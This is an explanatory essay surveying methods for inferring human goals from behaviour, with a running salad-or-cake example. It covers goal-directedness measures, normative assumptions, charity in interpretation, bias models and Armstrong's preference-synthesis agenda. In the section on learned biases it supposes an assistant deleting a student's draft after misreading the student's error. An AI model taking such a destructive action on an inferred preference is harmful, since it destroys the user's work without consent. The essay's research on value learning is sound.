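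MEG is less strict about degenerate rewards than Kosoy's criterion. A constant reward scores zero, as does any goal that the person's actions cannot affect. But β can be negative, so a mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, and a sign-flipped reward always ties with the original. MacDermott and colleagues argue that this suits a measure of whether a result could be an accident, and mention that the observer could make the score negative when a policy does worse than chance. A reward copied from a deterministic policy gets the maximum score. To avoid this, they let the observer restrict goals to variables other than the actions, such as where the mouse ends up. They note that the observer could instead penalise complex utility functions.

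The MEG experiments show why a high score need not identify the right goal. In a grid of 4 by 10 squares, an agent has to reach a goal without being blown over a cliff. As the agent's actions became more random, its MEG fell towards zero, as it should. When the agent stayed optimal but the goal grew from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, its MEG for the true goal fell, because a larger goal is easier to reach. Its MEG for whichever utility function best predicted its behaviour stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares explained its behaviour better than the true one.

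Xu and Rivera's measure gives even less information about which goal someone has. It compares how likely a policy is to result from optimising a randomly chosen reward with how likely it is to result from choosing actions at random. As a stand-in for simplicity, they favour *sparse* rewards, which are near zero almost everywhere. In 10,000 small random environments, a simple classifier could often tell optimised policies from random ones, mainly because optimised policies stayed in the same place less. However, the classifiers they tried in these environments were not good enough to tell whether the reward behind an optimised policy was sparse.

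### When failure follows a pattern

Mira's behaviour is hard for all these measures to handle because, on the temptation account, her failures follow a pattern. The table gives scores for three goals. The agents and devices scores are each goal's share of the agent probability, based on the earlier record of 20 lunches. The MEG scores use her usual rates and assume that she orders half her lunches ahead. The scores for Kosoy's g assume that the predictable Mira visits 20 canteens and always takes salad when she orders ahead and cake at the counter. There are two situations at each canteen, and the baseline chooses between salad and cake with equal probability in each of the 40.

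| Measure | Salad is always better | Cake is always better | Salad ahead, cake at the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and devices, share of agent probability | Under 1% | Under 1% | About 99% |
| MEG per lunch | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.28 |
| Kosoy's g, in bits | 0.8 | 0.8 | 40 |

The last column shows the goal in the respectability account, which scores best on every measure. The temptation account belongs in the first column, because under it salad is better for Mira everywhere, and it scores no better than the opposite goal. An observer who left the third goal off the list would conclude from the 20 lunches, at odds of 65 to 1, that Mira is a device. With that goal included, the odds are nearly even. Allowing her to switch goals would not help the temptation account either, since she would then want salad in the evening and cake at noon, and would never make a mistake.

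The third goal's extra length is not enough to favour the temptation explanation. In the earlier toy code, separate rewards for the two situations took 13 more bits than a single preference, but here they add 39 bits to g. Using a simplicity prior as the baseline would remove most of this advantage, because Mira's rule is so short that following it would not count as an achievement. But then no goal would score well, and the observer would learn little about what she wants.

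*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), a simplified version of PreDCA, claims that the criterion will explain irrational behaviour as lower competence and will not add strange exceptions to the goal. This is true of errors without a pattern. Suppose a colleague wants salad but takes cake by mistake in four randomly chosen situations out of the 40. Under a plain preference for salad, g is 23.4 bits. Building the four exceptions into the goal would raise g to 40, a gain of 16.6 bits, but specifying how many there are and where they occur takes about 22 bits, so the criterion treats them as mistakes. Mira makes five times as many, but hers are easy to describe because they all happen at the counter.

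Her mistakes can even make the evidence favour the wrong preference. If 30 of the 40 situations were at the counter and only 10 involved ordering ahead, the evidence would favour a simple preference for cake over a simple preference for salad by about 900 to 1. An assistant choosing between these two preferences would serve cake every day, which is the worst it could do if the temptation account is correct.

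*Finding Goals in the World Model* recognises that people may have very low g by the goals they would endorse, in which case the method would return a simple goal whose best outcomes they would reject. It considers it more likely that people are imperfect but fairly good at pursuing what they want. It also suggests making the likelihood rise with g up to a point and then fall, since nobody is perfectly competent. The observer would then know how often to expect mistakes, but the difficulty in Mira's case is knowing where they occur, which would require something like an explicit model of her biases.

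The deeper objection is that the criterion favours goals that a person's brain pursues effectively, regardless of whether the person would endorse them on reflection. If Mira's brain is very good at getting cake whenever cake is within reach, that counts as evidence that she values cake.

Kosoy replies to similar objections in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. People recognise irrational behaviour as irrational and usually change it when they learn about it. Kosoy therefore attributes it to limited information or computing power, errors that disappear with enough learning, or noise. Kosoy also argues that asking what an AI ought to do assumes that people have reasonably well-defined values. Preferences that change over time, as with hyperbolic discounting, may require extending the framework, or a person's successive selves may cooperate well enough to act as one agent.

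The first reply partly works in Mira's case. A full policy includes what she would do after reading about temptation, and she might start ordering every lunch ahead. The goal of eating cake at the counter would then fit her policy less well. But a rival goal could be to eat cake at the counter only until she has read about temptation. If that exception takes few bits to state, the rival goal can still rank higher under the criterion.

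## Assumptions about human error

Kosoy's criterion assumes that people achieve what they want more often than they fail. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a *normative assumption*. It concerns what people value or what counts as a mistake, and no observation of behaviour could establish it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must already share some normative assumptions. If Mira drops her tray, her colleagues all conclude that it was an accident and not something she wanted to do. The impossibility results apply to her colleagues as much as to a machine, so behaviour and a preference for simple explanations can't fully explain why they agree.

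People are far more confident in the intended explanation than a simplicity prior would make them, because they hardly ever consider the possibility that someone wants the opposite of everything they seem to want. Someone who accepts the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis could reply that the colleagues agree because the intended explanation is the shortest, but a simplicity prior would favour it over the sign-flipped explanation by only a few bits.

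The agreement has limits. Besides the cultural differences mentioned earlier, Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's views of their own values shift with the order of survey questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. Shared assumptions may be enough to tell whether dropping the tray was a mistake, but not whether Mira's cake is one.

### How much an observer has to assume

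Armstrong's two bits are enough to select the intended pair from a list of four that also contains its three standard degenerate rivals. Excluding those rivals still leaves near-copies of them, such as a habit table combined with a slight preference for Tuesdays, so ruling out the near-copies as well takes many more bits.

In one of the earlier invented examples, Mira's policy took 1,000 bits to describe and the intended pair took 1,300. An observer who already has the policy therefore needs about 300 more bits to identify the intended pair. Specifying the pair by hand, in Armstrong's sense, means supplying those bits one exclusion at a time.

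A 20-bit rule can't supply 300 bits by itself, but an observer can use it to work out where to find the rest. For example, the rule might be that people's remarks are usually sincere, or that tennis players want to win. Armstrong and Mindermann hope for a minimal set of assumptions like these, from which an observer could infer everything else given enough data. For each proposal below, we therefore need to know what it assumes, what the observer learns from data, and what goes wrong if the assumption is false.

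### How people read one another's choices

If people share assumptions about each other, psychologists can try to discover those assumptions. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017), participants ranked 47 choices between bundles of items by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked one particular item, X.

Participants in a study by Jern and colleagues ranked choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked item X. They ranked a choice of X alone over a bundle of four other items highest, and a choice of X with three other items over a single different item near the bottom. Jern and colleagues explain such rankings with a model in which people choose noisily, following the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items.

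Suppose every item is normally worth 1. Someone with ordinary tastes would take X alone over four other items only 5% of the time, while someone who values X at 5 would do so 73% of the time. This choice is therefore about 15 times as likely if the person strongly likes X. Both people would nearly always take four items over one, so the other choice is only 1.05 times as likely if the person strongly likes X.

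The model's predictions agreed with the participants' rankings. In another experiment, Jern and colleagues found that participants did not expect choosers to maximise utility perfectly. People seem to assume that others are competent but imperfect, at least when they know nothing else about them. The choosers were hypothetical, so the experiments could test how people infer preferences but not whether their inferences were correct.

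### Charity and radical interpretation

Philosophers have tried to state such assumptions. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson asked how someone could start to interpret a speaker of a completely unknown language. Speakers accept a sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, so an interpreter can explain the same acceptance with many combinations of meaning and belief. In one of Davidson's examples, a friend points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, a slightly different type of sailing boat. The friend may have misjudged the boat or may use the word differently.

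Davidson's solution was the principle of *charity*, on which an interpreter should read speakers as consistent and right about most things by the interpreter's own standards. He did not think interpreters could learn this principle from evidence, because they need it before they can treat anything as evidence of what a speaker believes.

David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) is closer to the problem of Mira's lunches. Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and trying to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. One of his constraints, *rationalisation*, requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. His version of charity requires Karl to believe and desire what he ought to, which may mean what we would have believed and desired in his place.

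In the terms used here, rationalisation mainly restricts the planner and charity mainly restricts the reward. Reversal violates rationalisation because it gives Mira desires that are reasons to do the opposite of what she does. Habit also violates it, because it gives her no desires. Self-copying satisfies rationalisation but conflicts with charity, because hardly anyone has a basic desire to do exactly what they do.

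That leaves temptation and respectability. Rationalisation favours respectability, which gives Mira a good reason for every lunch. A common objection to charity is that it overstates people's rationality in this way. In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed replacing it with a principle of *humanity*, under which interpreters look for beliefs and desires that relate to each other and to the world as their own do. An interpreter who has eaten cake after deciding not to can then attribute the same lapse to Mira.

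The principle of humanity allows for error, but it relies on the interpreter being similar to the person they interpret. An interpreter who cares a lot about health may find temptation the obvious explanation of Mira's behaviour, while one who loves cake may find respectability more natural. An interpreter who differs from Mira can mistake their own values for Mira's.

### A short list of named errors

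Evans and colleagues made the assumption precise enough for a computer to use. For each error on their list (impatience, false beliefs and random noise), they gave every strength within a fixed range the same prior probability.

One of their agents takes a long route to a vegetarian café instead of a shorter one past a doughnut shop. A sophisticated agent might do this to escape temptation. But if the longer route also passes a noodle shop that is closed, the agent may have set out for noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. The walk is then evidence that the agent likes noodles, provided it believed the noodle shop was open.

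Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain either this walk or one in which the agent seems to head for the café but ends up eating doughnuts. Most of the common explanations matched one on the computer's list. For both walks, people and the computer gave the same three types of explanation as most likely, and both ranked false beliefs and unusual preferences above temptation.

Temptation did poorly because it fits only a narrow range of values. The predictable Mira always has salad when she orders ahead and cake at the counter. Under the earlier discounting formula with k = 1, she chooses cake at the counter only if it is worth more than half as much as salad, and salad the evening before only if cake is worth less than two-thirds as much. Most values would not produce this pattern, so an observer who starts with equal credence in all values gives the temptation account less weight.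 When Evans and colleagues first showed 120 other people two episodes suggesting that the agent preferred the café, they rated temptation, or the effort to avoid it, as the best explanation.

In the last experiment, 50 participants judged the agent who ate doughnuts twice and visited the café once. Of these, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, close to the model's probability of 0.59. This is weak support for the model, since 27 people out of 50 is hardly different from an even split. The share of people who hold a view is also a different quantity from the probability that the view is correct. The 0.59 would be higher if the model's prior gave less weight to very noisy choice.

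These comparisons use human judgement as the standard of correctness. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and say that finding alternatives is a priority. Their method can learn from behaviour which errors from a list someone makes, but the list itself comes from psychologists.

If a method assumes the wrong kind of human error, its inferences about what a person values can be badly wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who knows only about impatience might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

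### Learning how people err

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid such lists by training a neural network to act as the planner. The network receives a map and a reward function and predicts what the person will do. Once it predicts well, the observer can hold it fixed and adjust an unknown reward until the predictions match the person's behaviour.

"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" describes methods for inferring both how a person plans and what rewards they pursue from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that this would fail without further assumptions. One assumption in the paper is that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. The paper compares two ways of adding to it. In the first, the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks and learns the planner from those. In the second, the observer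 knows no rewards but first trains a neural network, which models the planner, to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

The experiments tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated agent, including impatient, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, each with and without noise. The agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards. There were 8,000 demonstrations, and the first method was given the reward for 7,000 of them. The table shows how much of the attainable reward an assistant would get by acting on the inferred reward.

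| What the observer assumes | Average share of attainable reward |
|---|---|
| Known rewards in 7,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Planner starts near optimal | 86.4% |
| Agent is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 2.6% |

The method in the last row predicted behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues kept the rewards but moved the walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 64% for the method that started near optimality. An observer who chose a method by its predictions would therefore have chosen the one whose inferred rewards were almost useless.

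The flexible planner also did worse than exact planning when the agent was optimal. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planning procedure that assumed near-optimal behaviour, the share for an optimal agent rose to 98.1%, from 88.5% for the network that started near optimality. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, it fell to 8.7%. They concluded that observers would need a compromise between learning biases from data and relying on known ones. Better networks should narrow the gap with exact planning, but they won't fix the method in the last row, which failed because nothing in the data distinguished a planner that pursues rewards from one that avoids them.

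Known rewards help with this problem in particular. If we know that someone wants to win at tennis, and they play to win, their planner can't be one that reverses every goal. An explanation could still reverse Mira's values only at lunch, but it would need an extra clause for that exception. A simplicity prior would then favour the intended sign by the length of that clause.

This works only if Mira makes the same kinds of mistakes at lunch as at tennis. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the planner is constant across tasks, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. Someone also has to supply the known rewards. If a researcher labels Mira's evening snacks as attempts to eat healthily when she eats them for enjoyment, the network will learn that she is weak-willed and apply that conclusion to her lunches.

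### Errors as a source of information

An observer who knows how a person errs can learn more from an error than from a correct decision. If a perfectly patient Mira always chose salad, the observer would learn only that she valued it more than cake. The observer can infer from the impatient Mira's switch that cake is worth between half and two-thirds as much to her as salad.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this idea on eight types of error. They modelled errors such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control by altering different parts of the standard formula for optimal planning. They simulated people with each error in 20 small random environments. The observer knew the error and its strength, and had to identify the reward from 64 possibilities. For seven of the eight types, at least one strength of the error made the reward easier to identify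 than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four, so the observer gave the true reward a typical probability of 25%, no better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only when the reward gave enough weight to speed, so the typical probability rose to 50%.

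When the observer wrongly assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess. But knowing the right type of error often helped, even when the observer was wrong about the error's strength. Assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness also gave better results than assuming Boltzmann-rationality. The last two results are encouraging because Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate.

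These results assume that the observer knows roughly how the person errs. If Mira actually orders salad to look respectable, the conclusion that cake is worth between half and two-thirds as much to her is precise but wrong. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because nobody can check a real person's true reward. If experimenters asked people for their rewards and misjudged how people report them, the experimenters could not detect the mistake from the data.

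Sometimes the observer can assume less than perfect rationality. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* considers people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing the facts, and whose preferences are a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. For example, a doctor who treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20% acts as if missing a case were four times as bad as treating a healthy person. The paper gives conditions under which an observer can identify the exact trade-off even if the person does not decide optimally. The observer must still assume some connection between the person's decisions and their preferences.

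### Imperfect memory

More recently, *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) extended the list of errors by modelling people who act sensibly on beliefs that forgetting has distorted. The simulated agent looks at an object in one room, then has to walk to whichever of two exits shows the same object. At every step, each memory of the object has a fixed chance of disappearing.

An agent with perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the right exit. If its chance of forgetting is 40%, it stays to look several times, and if the chance is 70%, it may turn back to check. An agent with no memory guesses without looking.

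The observer uses these movements to estimate how forgetful the agent is. The error in the estimate fell by 90% within 45 steps. An assistant that used the estimates learned to leave agents with good memories alone, to remind moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and to tell the most forgetful ones where to go.

The observer in this experiment already knows that the agent wants to reach the right exit and that any errors come from forgetting. Zhu and colleagues therefore show how to learn the strength of a known type of error, the part of the problem that Shah and colleagues solved with known rewards. An observer who didn't know the goal might think that an agent who turned back liked the first room.

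Two methods from 2026, described earlier, instead assume only that each person's losses stay within a known limit, or that a learner's average regret falls to zero. They don't specify which errors people make. Such assumptions are more likely to be true than a detailed list of biases, but they rule out fewer possible rewards.

### Looking for preferences inside the person

Armstrong's own proposals draw on more than behaviour. In an appendix to his paper with Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and will win unless Bob holds the two remaining tens. From the cards alone, the chance of that is one in 990. Alice stays in the hand, although Bob has been betting very confidently.

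She may be trying to win money and trusting the odds. Or she may be trying to flatter Bob by letting him win, having inferred from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but either explanation fits what she does.

The appendix gives a short program for each version of Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if that chance is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below a half. An observer who could read Alice's program would know her goal, if its variables meant what their names suggested. For a human brain, someone would first have to solve the *symbol grounding* problem of working out which patterns of activity stand for Bob, the cards and winning.

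Armstrong based a research agenda on this approach in 2019. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people build in the right assumptions and leave most of the inference to the AI.

The main assumption is that preferences are comparisons people make in their own mental models. When someone thinks they would rather not walk down an alley and be mugged, they compare two situations that differ in one respect. Armstrong calls this a *partial preference*. Since people have only a few such thoughts at any moment, he also counts those they would have if asked a brief question that did not push them into an unusual state of mind.

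Each partial preference has a weight that depends on how strongly the person holds it. *Meta-preferences*, which are the person's preferences about their own preferences, can raise or lower these weights. The procedure groups similar preferences, extends them to new situations and adds them up into a single utility function.

Suppose Mira's desire for cake at the counter has a weight of 5 and her desire to eat healthily has a weight of 4. She also wishes that cravings had less influence on her. If this wish halves the weight of the craving, salad scores higher, 4 to 2.5. If it reduces the weight by only 10%, cake scores higher, 4.5 to 4. The result depends on how the procedure measures the strength of each thought and how much it lets meta-preferences, such as Mira's wish, change the other weights.

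Once someone had specified what to measure, an AI could learn the weights from questions or brain recordings, but it could not learn from the same data that these thoughts are what matters. Armstrong accepts this and describes the procedure as constructing a utility function, not discovering an existing one. He relies partly on people's strongest preferences to prevent disasters. For example, if a badly chosen rule seemed to favour killing everyone, the nearly universal preference against this should outweigh the rule.

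One reader objected that people can value conscious happiness without being able to say which physical systems are conscious, and doubted that machine learning could extend such a preference to every possible case. Armstrong replied that this was part of the symbol grounding problem and agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve it.

A later post, *Full toy model for preference learning*, applies the procedure to a simple agent whose preferences are contradictory and incomplete. The example suggests there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than the one in the agenda. If two rules for combining partial preferences led to different lunches for Mira, her partial preferences alone could not show which rule was right, so choosing one would require another normative assumption.
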